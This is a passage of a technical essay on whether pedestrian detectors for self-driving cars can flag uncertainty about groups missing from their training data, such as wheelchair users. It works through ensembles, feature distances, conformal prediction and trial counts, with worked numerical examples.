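Entropy is 1 at a score of 0.5 and 0 at a score of 0 or 1. The entropy of the networks' average score is the total uncertainty. The average of the entropies of each network's score is the aleatoric part, and the total minus the aleatoric part is the epistemic part.

| Scores of four networks | Average score | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
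| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average score, but the calculation correctly distinguishes them. The third row could be a wheelchair user whom all four networks have learned to classify as a cart, in which case their agreement would wrongly suggest that they had enough data about wheelchair users.

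Ensembles did well in the 2019 comparison on images with noise, blur and similar distortions, which affect images of every class. These results are weaker evidence of how ensembles handle a kind of person missing from the training data.

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would remove all uncertainty about a network's weights, but the network would still have no information about aeroplanes. To illustrate this, they trained a final layer, with an approximate probability distribution over its weights, to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer became worse at flagging other classes, until it did little better than a layer with fixed weights.

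The experiment is weak evidence about large networks, because a single layer has so few weights that ordinary images can determine all of them. In a large network, the training loss does not determine the scores for missing groups, and whether separately trained networks differ on those groups depends on chance. Still, another million images of people on foot would make pedestrian detectors agree more, even if none of the images showed a wheelchair user.

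### Uncertainty that grows with distance

A Gaussian process builds the distance in directly. It treats the log-odds as an unknown function whose values are similar for similar inputs, so each labelled case reduces the uncertainty nearby and has almost no effect far away. In a simplified version, *n* labelled cases lie together at a distance *d* from the new input, and each provides a noisy measurement of the log-odds. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the remaining variance is

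$$v(d)=1-\frac{e^{-d^2}}{1+1/n}.$$

For 100 labelled cases, the variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0 from the data, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Far from the data it returns to the prior value of 1, so a high variance can serve as a warning that the detector lacks data about what it sees.

As with the LCE, engineers measure the distance between a network's features, so the same difficulty arises. If the network gives a wheelchair user and a luggage trolley nearly the same features, *d* is close to 0 and the variance is close to 0.01. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) note in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* that some researchers therefore constrain training so that the network keeps more of the differences between images. This constraint applies to all differences, including lighting and background, rather than specifically to those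 that distinguish a seated person from a trolley.

### Density in feature space

A cheaper method works on a network that engineers have already trained. It records the average features $\mu_c$ of each class *c* and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input with features *z* is

$$D(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

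Dividing by the normal variation makes rare deviations count more. Suppose one feature tracks body size, with a standard deviation of 1 among pedestrians, and an unrelated feature tracks wheel-like shapes, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance if it is in the body-size feature and 25 if it is in the wheel-shape feature.

This works only if the network has a feature for wheel shapes, and training may not have produced one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

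Even when useful features exist, useless ones can obscure them in the distance. On four networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers had to look at the unknown images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set made the results worse on others. Results improved slowly with model size. With the largest model they tested, even a classifier trained on labelled known and unknown images had an error of more than 5%.

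Another option is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works when its examples resemble the objects that appear later. To cover wheelchair users this way, engineers would need images of them, which they could instead label as people.

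### Lowering confidence for unusual inputs

Some methods use unfamiliarity to adjust the score itself. Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input *x* as

$$a(x)=-\max_y\,\log P(x\mid y),$$

so an input is atypical if it would be improbable in every class *y*. They estimate the probabilities by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, which makes atypicality a rescaled Mahalanobis distance.

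The table shows by how many percentage points a small classifier's confidence exceeded its accuracy in a test on ImageNet together with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions.

| Confidence | Most typical fifth of images | Middle fifth | Least typical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 to 0.66 | 5 | 19 | 27 |
| 0.66 to 0.94 | 4 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.94 to 1.00 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

At the same confidence, the classifier was far more overconfident on unusual images. Their correction therefore uses a temperature that depends on atypicality, plus a fixed adjustment for each class. For a yes-or-no detector it would take the form

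$$\text{new log-odds}=\varphi(a)\times\text{old log-odds}+b,$$

where φ is a quadratic function with three coefficients fitted on calibration data. Take an unusual region with a score of 0.02, and let *b* be zero. If φ is 0.5, the new score is 0.125, still below a threshold of 0.3. If φ is 0.2, the new score is 0.31 and the region passes. Every other region that is equally unusual and has the same score passes with it.

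The strongest result is for groups in Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs with nine diagnostic classes. The researchers compared their method, which used no skin-tone labels, with ordinary temperature scaling and with a separate temperature for each range of skin tones. Their method's accuracy was 0.69 in its worst group, higher than the other methods' 0.63 in their best group. Its ECE in the worst group was 0.072, close to the other methods' best of 0.062.

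Part of the gain in accuracy must come from the class adjustment, because adjusting the temperature alone never changes which class has the highest score. The calibration data included 555 images of the two darkest skin types, so the experiment shows that atypicality can stand in for missing group labels, but not that it can make up for missing images.

A related group of methods corrects for proximity, meaning how close an input is to its nearest neighbours. Barbera and colleagues credit Xiong and colleagues (2023) with identifying proximity bias, the tendency of models to be badly calibrated where data are sparse. One remedy is to sort cases by both score and density and recalibrate each combination. Barbera and colleagues use an invented example to show how this can fail. Two groups of equal size have the same score, 0.6, and the same low density, but their true frequencies are 0.55 and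 0.65. The correction leaves both scores at 0.6.

The same thing could happen on the road, with much larger errors. Wheelchair users and abandoned shopping trolleys may be equally rare in the data and get the same score. Density shows that both are unusual, but it can't show that the wheelchair users' score should go up and the trolleys' score should go down.

Barbera and colleagues train a small additional network that produces new features and scores together. One part of its loss penalises differences between an input's scores and its neighbours' outcomes, and another draws similar cases with the same label closer together. The method looks up neighbours only during training, so the finished network runs quickly.

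On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average local calibration error to 0.0078, compared with 0.010 for the best alternative. Accuracy also rose on all three test datasets, by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. The worst local error was harder to reduce. On CIFAR-100, where each class has at most 600 images, it was 0.702, nearly the same as the 0.703 with Platt scaling.

Their theory indicates why sparse groups remain difficult. It bounds the difference in outcomes between a dense and a sparse group with similar scores, and one term of the bound grows as the smaller group shrinks. For a yes-or-no question at 95% confidence, that term is about 4 percentage points when the smaller group has 2,000 cases, about 36 points when it has 20, and unlimited when it has none.

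### Rejecting a whole image

In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) define a task in which a detector may reject an image and leave the decision to a person. They argue that rejecting individual objects is poorly defined, because detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background.

Their rejection rule needs no extra training. It takes the three highest-scoring boxes in an image, subtracts each score from 1 and averages the results. If the average exceeds a limit, the detector rejects the image. To set the limit without unfamiliar images, the researchers used ordinary images with the labelled objects blanked out.

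Two driving detectors were trained on one set of street images and tested on 45,000 from another, along with 110,000 images that contained none of the known classes. Both had an AUROC of about 0.97. For detectors of everyday objects, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.95 overall, but only 0.84 to 0.86 on the unknown images that most resembled the training data.

These are good results for the task, but the rule would not protect a wheelchair user in traffic. Suppose the three highest-scoring boxes are cars with scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95. The image's uncertainty is 0.03, and the detector accepts the image. The uncertainty would be the same whether the detector gave the wheelchair user a low score or drew no box around them at all.

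The researchers attribute the high AUROC to training on perhaps a thousand times more background regions than objects, which discourages high scores on unfamiliar things. But a low score is the dangerous error when the unfamiliar thing is a person, such as the one lying in the road in the earlier example.

### Flagging single objects

Lee and colleagues' method, PLUM, tests each box separately. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of the features inside a box and compares it with the distances of known objects in boxes of similar size. It also compares boxes at the edge of the image only with other boxes at the edge. PLUM flags a box if few of the comparable known objects are as unusual. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM flagged the box because only 0.2% of comparable known objects were that unusual.

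With one limit for all boxes, a test that should have flagged 5% of known objects flagged between 0.05% and 20% of them, depending on their size and position. By comparing boxes by size, PLUM narrowed this range to between 0.8% and 7.5%. It also raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93 for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 everyday classes.

The choice of layer mattered as much. The table lists PLUM's AUROC with different parts of the same detector, ordered from the image to the output.

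| Part of the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last stage of the general feature extractor | 0.93 |
| Layers that combine features of different scales | 0.82 |
| First layer of the box classifier | 0.60 |
| Second layer of the box classifier | 0.65 |
| Class outputs | 0.77 |

The later layers serve only to recognise the known classes, and the distance signal largely disappears there. This fits the overlap between cats and dogs that Li and colleagues found in the last layer before the output. It also weakens their conclusion, because an earlier layer of the same network may still contain the missing information.

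On BDD100K street images, PLUM had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, the best among methods that use no external model. When set to accept 95% of known objects, it still accepted 14% to 24% of unknown ones. With PASCAL VOC, it accepted 29% to 44% of unknown objects and treated a zebra that resembled a horse as a known object.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the method was responding to the objects. They placed boxes on empty background in the known and unknown images, where the method should find no difference. For BDD100K, the result was within 0.06 of the ideal 0.5. For one of the combinations with PASCAL VOC, it was 0.735, so part of the method's success on that combination came from differences in photographic style between the datasets.

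### What the benchmarks leave out

Most studies of unknown objects, including this one, use a benchmark that takes its known objects from PASCAL VOC or BDD100K and its unknown objects from two other photograph collections. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found people, and parts of people, in images that should have contained only unknown objects. A method that correctly treats such a person as known gets a lower score.

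A more serious flaw is that the benchmark scores only the boxes a detector reports. A standard detector trained on BDD100K reported nothing in 59% of the unknown images from one collection and 45% of those from the other. Those images have no effect on the AUROC, however many objects they contain.

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images and counted how many of the labelled unknown objects each method found. On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of the objects that resembled the known classes and between 3% and 9% of those that differed most. The similar objects were easier to find but were more often mistaken for a known class, while the methods mostly drew no box around the very different ones. The AUROC barely differed between these cases. The exact percentages depend on the detection threshold, since lowering it would produce more candidates to test, as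 the researchers point out.

These benchmarks define an unknown object as one whose class is missing from the detector's list. Because "person" is on the list, a perfect test would classify a wheelchair user as known, even if the training data included no wheelchair users. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize when it lacks data about some kinds of people.

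### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

How unfamiliar a person looks is only loosely connected to whether a detector misses them. A detector can miss an ordinary pedestrian who is small or half hidden, yet easily detect someone in a carnival costume. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested how well several methods could predict whether a standard detector had missed anyone in an everyday photograph. Three measures of unfamiliarity had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54, almost the same as guessing.

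Their own method learns from examples of success and failure. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model trained without labels, and treats a mismatch as a sign that the detector has missed someone. Its AUROC was 0.93. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the images, 84.5% in the images that this method accepted, and about 65% in those that the measures of unfamiliarity accepted.

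Some of that gain probably comes from rejecting crowded images, where at least one miss is more likely. The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar images. Across drawings, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad weather, the detector found 29.1% of the people without a filter, 34.2% with the new method and 32.8% with the best measure of unfamiliarity. The method learns from labelled misses, so if the labelled images contain no wheelchair users, it has no examples of missed wheelchair users to learn from.

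The other drawback is false alarms. If a test flags 5% of familiar objects and each street scene contains 20 of them, 64% of images will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Now suppose that one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, and that the test flags 80% of wheelchair users and 5% of everyone else. Of 200,000 pedestrians, it flags 80 wheelchair users and 9,995 other people, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred concerns a wheelchair user. A car could slow slightly for that many alarms, but it couldn't brake hard for each one.

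### A wheelchair user in front of the car

What a distance-based warning does for a wheelchair user depends on which training examples the network's features place closest to them.

| Closest training examples | Likely score | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrians | High | No | The detector finds the person |
| Cyclists | High, but for a cyclist | No | The car may expect the wrong speed and path |
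| Carts and parked bicycles | Low | No | The detector misses the person without a warning |
| None are close | Unpredictable | Yes, if there is a box | The car can respond with caution |

The warning is most needed in the third case, but the distance is small there because the network's features for the person resemble those for a cart, which is also why the score is low. An earlier layer might still separate wheelchair users from carts, as one did giraffes from horses, but none of these studies tested that.

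In the fourth case, a warning is possible only if the detector proposes a box. On BDD100K, PLUM tested only boxes that scored above 0.40, so it would not have tested a box around a wheelchair user that scored 0.10. Engineers could test every candidate box instead, but with 300 candidates per image and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that would produce about 15 false alarms per image. A person with no candidate box would still get no uncertainty estimate.

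### Would lidar or radar help?

A second sensor could fill this gap if its errors had different causes. Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. A wheelchair user reflects both, whether or not the training set includes wheelchair users. Software can therefore detect that something solid is in the lane without identifying it.

The benefit of adding lidar depends on how its measurements are processed. Suppose a camera detector misses 20% of wheelchair users and a lidar detector misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 2%. If the lidar detector is also a network that learned from data without wheelchair users, the two may miss the same people, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%. A simple check for obstacles avoids this shared cause of failure, but it also reacts to bushes, steam and litter, so false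 alarms become a problem again.

Road tests give some reason for caution about relying on extra sensors. Some of the cars in ADAC's trials combined a camera with radar, yet only one passed the test with the child in reflective clothing. The Uber system had already detected Elaine Herzberg, so another sensor would only have added evidence that something was there. The software also had to brake for an object it could not classify.

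## What would justified confidence require for a group with no data?

When a detector's data has no examples of a group, engineers can justify a confidence score for that group only with new data or with an assumption that ties the group to people who are in the data. A statistical guarantee doesn't remove this requirement. Conformal prediction, the best-known source of such guarantees, requires very few assumptions, but it guarantees only an average success rate over traffic that resembles the calibration data, which can leave a group that makes up 2% of that traffic with no protection.

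### Conformal prediction step by step

A conformal method outputs a set of possible answers. For a region of a street image, the set can contain "person", "no person" or both. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction, for numerical outcomes. It also works with a yes-or-no detector.

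1. Engineers set aside *n* labelled regions that the network has not trained on.
2. For each region they compute an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer.
3. They choose an accepted error rate α, sort the error scores from low to high, and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off *q*.
4. For a new region, they try each answer in turn and keep those whose error score would be at most *q*.

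With 999 regions and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 900th error score. Suppose it is 0.6.

| Detector's score | Error score of "person" | Error score of "no person" | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Person |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Both |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | No person |

The set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time if the new region is exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that the order of the 1,000 regions carries no information. The error score of the new region's correct answer is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, and the set contains that answer whenever the rank is among the lowest 900. This holds for any network, even a very bad one, though a very bad network's sets would mostly contain both answers.

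### How 90% coverage can leave a group with none

Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the truth. Suppose wheelchair users are 2% of the people a detector meets, and it scores all of them at 0.02. Their sets contain only "no person", so their coverage is zero. If everyone else has a coverage of 91.8%, the average is

$$0.98\times91.8\%+0.02\times0\%=90\%,$$

and the guarantee holds. Barber and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25.

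Engineers could demand higher overall coverage. If a group making up 2% of the population had an error rate above 10%, the overall error rate would be above 0.2%. Overall coverage of 99.8% therefore guarantees at least 90% coverage for every group of that size, listed or not. The same guarantee for a group making up one in 2,000 of the population would require overall coverage of 99.995%. The cut-off *q* would be so high that many sets would contain both answers. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical outcomes, no method that works for every possible population can do substantially better than this crude solution.

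Guarantees for every individual input are even harder to achieve. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that a method with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input that does not recur exactly. For a yes-or-no question, the equivalent is a set containing both answers. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) also describes the resulting sets as trivial. This happens because an exact image almost never appears twice. However many similar images the engineers have labelled, the true probability might be very different for this one, and a method that makes no assumptions has to allow for that.

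A method can satisfy the guarantee for every individual while ignoring the image. It returns both answers with a probability of 90% and an empty set otherwise. This gives everyone exactly 90% coverage, but the output gives the vehicle no information about what is in the image.

### Guarantees for groups on a list

Engineers can get useful guarantees once they list the groups they care about. The simplest approach is to compute a separate cut-off for each group. As *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, these groups may depend on the label as well as the image. Engineers can therefore ask for 90% coverage among real wheelchair users without labelling any empty wheelchairs. This guarantee covers how often these people are detected, but the score can still be miscalibrated.

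With nine labelled wheelchair users and α = 0.1, the rule puts the cut-off at position 9, which is the worst of the nine error scores. With eight, the position is still 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method sets the cut-off to infinity and "person" stays in every set. The same happens with no labelled wheelchair users. The guarantee still holds, but only because the method never rules out a person. As with multicalibration, the vehicle also has to recognise the wheeled frame to apply the right cut-off.

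Groups can overlap, since a person may use a wheelchair and also be out at night. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle this with a cut-off that varies with the input. For a collection of *K* groups, they prove that the coverage of each group *G* satisfies

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\text{coverage in }G\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{K}{(n+1)\,P(G)},$$

where *P*(*G*) is the group's share of the population. The upper limit matters because a method can always reach 90% by putting both answers in the set. With 20 groups and 10,000 labelled cases, a group with a 20% share has a coverage between 90% and 91%. For a 2% group the upper limit is already 100%, so nothing in the bound prevents sets that are far too large.

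### Conformal methods for driving

Recent work on driving mostly applies conformal prediction to boxes that a detector has already drawn. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) enlarge each box so that it contains the whole object at a chosen rate. They allow a 10% error for each of the four coordinates, which guarantees at least 60% coverage for the complete box. Fixed-width margins achieved 75%, 74% and 72% coverage on three driving datasets. Margins that grew with the detector's estimate of image noise fitted more tightly and achieved 70% to 72%.

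The third dataset, CODA, was new to the detector, which had been trained on BDD100K street images. But the researchers drew each dataset's calibration and test boxes from the same collection, so the conformal step had been calibrated on CODA. The 72% coverage on CODA therefore does not show that coverage would hold in conditions missing from the calibration data. Ries and colleagues also found that enlarging the boxes corrected fewer badly placed detections on CODA than on the familiar datasets. All of these figures exclude objects without a box.

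Conformal risk control can include missed objects. It chooses a threshold that keeps an average loss, such as the share of people missed, within a limit. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average loss on *n* calibration images at threshold τ, the method takes the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Even if there are no misses in calibration, certifying a limit of 1% requires at least 99 images. The left side of the inequality is 1 when there are no images, so the method can't certify any limit below 100%.

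Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply this idea in sequence, first setting the confidence threshold and then choosing box margins and sets of possible classes. When Taylor and colleagues ran the method on photographs of everyday objects, the overall error stayed within the 10% limit in all four configurations, but in three the sets contained an average of 38 to 67 classes. A guarantee of this kind can hold and still give a planner little to act on. The failure in fog described earlier, with one threshold for all weather, occurred in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data, so it was not an accident of sampling.

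*Passable for Whom?* (2026) comes closest to the problem of wheelchair users. It describes a system that learns from a few answers whether a particular person can get past an obstacle on the pavement. Conformal risk control limits how often the system wrongly calls a scene passable. The limit is an average over people, as the paper states, and does not hold separately for each person or mobility aid. It extends to new people, but only on the scenes used for calibration.

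Another option is to let the system decline to answer, as Kumar, Darabi and colleagues did in *Beyond Confidence: Adaptive Abstention in Dual-Threshold Conformal Prediction* (2025). As they made simulated weather worse, the share of inputs on which the system abstained rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. They tested it on ordinary photographs and three-dimensional object shapes, not street scenes. A rule that abstains when probabilities are low would also treat a wheelchair user as background if the detector gave "no person" a probability of 0.98.

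*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a robot that predicts where people around it will walk. The robot adapts its prediction regions as it moves, but the paper reports that their coverage can temporarily fall below the 90% target in unfamiliar scenes.

### Does a threshold survive a change of conditions?

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested this directly for cars detected by lidar. They chose an uncertainty threshold that kept the average share of wrong detections per frame below a limit. They then applied the same threshold at a greater distance, in rain, or with another dataset and its own detector.

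Thresholds chosen to limit the share of wrong detections to 10% for near objects or in clear weather often failed to do so for distant objects or in rain. In one rain test, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%, while the AUROC, the measure of separation used in most studies of unfamiliar objects, rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. A good AUROC in new conditions is therefore no evidence that the old threshold still works.

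With a limit of 1%, some transferred thresholds did pass, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A threshold can meet any limit on false alarms by rejecting nearly everything. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument also needs a separate limit on missed objects.

### Why reweighting needs overlap

If a group becomes more common on the road, engineers can give its calibration cases more weight. Suppose a wheeled frame appears in 2% of the regions in the calibration data and 20% of the regions on the road. Each case with a wheeled frame gets a weight of 20/2 = 10, and each other case gets 80/98, or about 0.82. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that coverage holds after this kind of change.

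If only two of 10,000 calibration cases show a wheeled frame and the share on the road is 2%, the weight rises to 100, and those two cases have to represent the whole group. If no cases show one, the weight would be 2% divided by zero, and there is no case to apply it to. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which requires every kind of input on the road to have some chance of appearing in the calibration data.

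Guarantees against many possible changes at once have the same limit. Gibbs and colleagues describe a change as multiplying the old distribution by a function *f*(*x*). Wherever the old distribution is zero, the product is zero too, so no choice of *f* produces a new group. Engineers must also choose the family of functions in advance, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that this requires knowing precisely which changes to expect. In that paper's experiments, Gibbs and colleagues' method gave much larger sets than necessary.

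Comparing network features instead of images can hide the lack of overlap between the old and new data, because wheelchair users may have nearly the same features as shopping carts. But reweighting also assumes that regions with similar features are equally likely to be people in both datasets. If 2% of the cart-like regions in the old data were people, a reweighted method would give the wheelchair users a 2% probability of being people.

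The overall damage is still limited. If an unseen group comes to make up 2% of the traffic and nothing else changes, total coverage falls from 90% to 88.2% at worst, even if the group's own coverage is zero.

### Three assumptions that could stand in for data

**Smoothness in a trusted feature space.** Engineers could assume that the true probability *Q* changes slowly between similar inputs:

$$|Q(x)-Q(x')|\le L\cdot d(x,x'),$$

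where *d* is the distance between network features and *L* limits the rate of change. Suppose the closest labelled group is people behind pushchairs, with a true probability of 0.7 at a distance of 0.2. With *L* = 1.5, the probability for a wheelchair user lies between 0.4 and 1. With *L* = 3, it lies between 0.1 and 1. At a threshold of 0.3, only the first range settles the decision.

Engineers can test this assumption on other groups without any images of wheelchair users. They can remove cyclists from every dataset, retrain the network, predict a range for cyclists and then check it against the removed labels. They can repeat this with other groups, such as people on scooters and people with walking frames. Suppose they do it for 19 groups and record the largest prediction error. If wheelchair users were exchangeable with those groups, the chance of a larger error for them would be at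 most 1 in 20. This is conformal prediction with whole groups as the cases. Exchangeability may not hold, because a group may be missing from the data for the same reason that it is hard to recognise. The engineers also have to remove each group from any earlier training on web photographs, or the test will be too easy.

**Shared body structure.** Wheelchair users have heads, shoulders and arms like other pedestrians, so a detector that relied on these parts should find wheelchair users too. But in the pose comparison described earlier, detectors missed people far more often when their legs were hidden, which is a reason not to assume that detectors work this way.

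A paired experiment could test the assumption more precisely. Engineers would film the same person at the same spot standing, sitting on an ordinary chair and sitting in a wheelchair. If the detector's score fell as soon as the person sat down, posture would be the problem. If it fell only in the wheelchair, the problem would be the wheels or frame. Because clothing, light and distance would stay the same, a few people could be enough to reveal a large effect. The experiment would not establish how often the detector misses wheelchair users in traffic.

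**A valid simulator.** Software can render thousands of wheelchair users in any street, but the results are useful only if a detector makes similar mistakes on rendered and real images. Engineers can check this on groups for which they have both kinds of image. Suppose a detector misses 4% of simulated wheelchair users, and for ten other groups its real miss rate was up to 6 points higher than in simulation. A cautious estimate of its real miss rate for wheelchair users would then be 10%. This assumes that wheelchairs are no harder to render than anything in the ten groups, but they may be, because they have thin spokes and reflective metal. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, argue that real tests remain essential because the way sensors interact with the real world is hard to simulate.

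### Staged and synthetic examples

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) recommend synthetic data for rare or dangerous scenes that would be expensive to record. Experiments with artificial fog have had mixed results on whether training on such data helps on real streets. Taylor and colleagues collected several of these experiments.

| Training | Test images | Change in average precision |
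|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog added to real street images | 33 real foggy images, cars only | 30.5 → 35.3 |
| Artificial fog added to photographs | Real hazy street images | 28.8 → 30.8 |
| The same, plus learned image filters | Real hazy street images | 28.8 → 37.1 |
| DA-Detect, a method for adapting to fog | Artificial fog | 23.4 → 42.3 |

The gain in the last row is the largest, and the only one measured on artificial fog. When Taylor and colleagues tested DA-Detect on real foggy images, it scored 20.4, against 21.4 for the detector they compared it with. The two tests differ in more than the fog, but the result is a clear reason not to judge synthetic data by testing on synthetic images.

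Fog also leaves a person's outline unchanged, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about synthetic people. A rendered wheelchair user may have the wrong posture or an unusually clean chair, and a network could learn these artefacts instead of the features of real users.

Staged recordings avoid rendering errors but introduce other problems. For example, a detector trained on the Montréal dataset described earlier may have learned to recognise the few wheelchairs and the car park in the recordings, rather than wheelchair users in general. To test transfer properly, researchers would train a detector on the staged scenes and compare how many wheelchair users it misses in ordinary traffic before and after that training.

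Searching existing recordings is cheaper than making new ones, but it only works if they contain the group. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) used a risk score to choose 200 of 1,000 driving frames for an audit. Small pedestrians appeared in 83% of the chosen frames, compared with 23.5% of a random selection. But only two of the 1,000 frames showed night scenes, so the method could choose at most those two. Once a search has found every example in the existing recordings, getting more requires new recordings.

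### What 300 trials without a miss would show

A modest amount of real data can put a useful limit on a miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can rule out, at 95% confidence, every *p* for which this chance is below 5%. For 300 trials, the highest rate that remains is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099,$$

or about 1%. A convenient approximation is 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Patel and Jung use the same formula to work out the smallest number of trials for a given limit.

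| Limit on the miss rate | Trials needed if none is missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One miss raises the requirement for the 1% limit from 299 to 473 trials, and three raise it to 773. Engineers have to set the number of trials beforehand, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level. Some good detectors will also fail. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss.

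Conformal risk control needs only 99 images for a 1% limit because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the miss rate averaged over many repetitions of the whole calibration procedure. If one particular detector has no misses in 99 trials, its miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

The trials must be independent. Frames from the same recording are not, so video should be counted by recording. Patel and Jung evaluated 240 combinations of data, limit and threshold. They got a definite answer for 168 when they counted every frame as a separate trial, but for only five when they counted whole recordings. Counted by recording, neither of their two datasets was large enough to demonstrate a 1% limit. The lidar version of the problem was therefore short of data even for cars, the most heavily labelled class in both datasets.

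For wheelchair users, one trial would be one encounter with a different person, place or chair. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a car in ordinary driving would have to pass about 600,000 pedestrians to collect 300 encounters. Inviting 300 wheelchair users to a set of real streets would be much faster, but the limit would apply only to those streets and that mix of people, which might not include anyone who pushes backwards with their feet.

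Setting a separate limit for each condition requires more trials. Combining day or night, dry or wet, and manual or powered wheelchairs gives eight cases, so 299 trials in each makes 2,392. To be 95% confident in all eight limits at once, engineers would need about 505 trials per case, or 4,040 altogether. That is expensive but feasible for a large carmaker, and far fewer than the billions of cases that some general bounds for local calibration require.

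These trials put an upper limit on the miss rate at one operating threshold. To find the correct confidence score, engineers would also need look-alikes, such as empty wheelchairs, in realistic proportions. If they then retrain the detector on the recordings, they need new people for the next test.

### Acting on a range of probabilities

Until such data exist, engineers may be able to justify giving the planner only a range of probabilities. Suppose the probability that a person is present lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and the vehicle slows at 0.3 or more. This range does not settle whether to slow down, because the vehicle should carry on at 0.1 but slow down at 0.8.

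Under a cautious rule, the vehicle acts on the upper end of the range and slows down. We can measure the drawback over 1,000 objects with this same range by counting each miss as 7/3 false alarms, the ratio that gives a threshold of 0.3.

| True probability | Cost of slowing for all 1,000 | Cost of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 233 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 1,867 |

Slowing costs 667 more than carrying on if the true probability is 0.1, but 1,667 less if it is 0.8. A planner designed to minimize its largest possible loss from a wrong choice should therefore slow down. Under this cost model, this means slowing whenever the midpoint of the range is above the threshold, and here the midpoint is 0.45.

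The two rules can disagree. If the range is 0.02 to 0.40, the vehicle slows when it uses the upper end but carries on when it uses the middle, 0.21. Using the upper end is more protective, but it makes the vehicle slow for almost everything it doesn't recognise. Frequent needless braking can cause rear-end collisions and may lead drivers to switch the system off.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating slowing as a single action. Suppose that easing off the accelerator when nobody is there costs 0.05 of a false alarm, because passengers barely notice it, and that it prevents half the harm of a miss. It is then worthwhile whenever

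$$p\ge\frac{0.05}{0.05+\tfrac12\times\tfrac73}\approx0.04.$$

The whole range from 0.1 to 0.8 lies above 0.04, so the vehicle can slow down gently without knowing the true probability. This gives it more time to get a closer view. It can reserve hard braking for cases where the lower end of the range is high enough.

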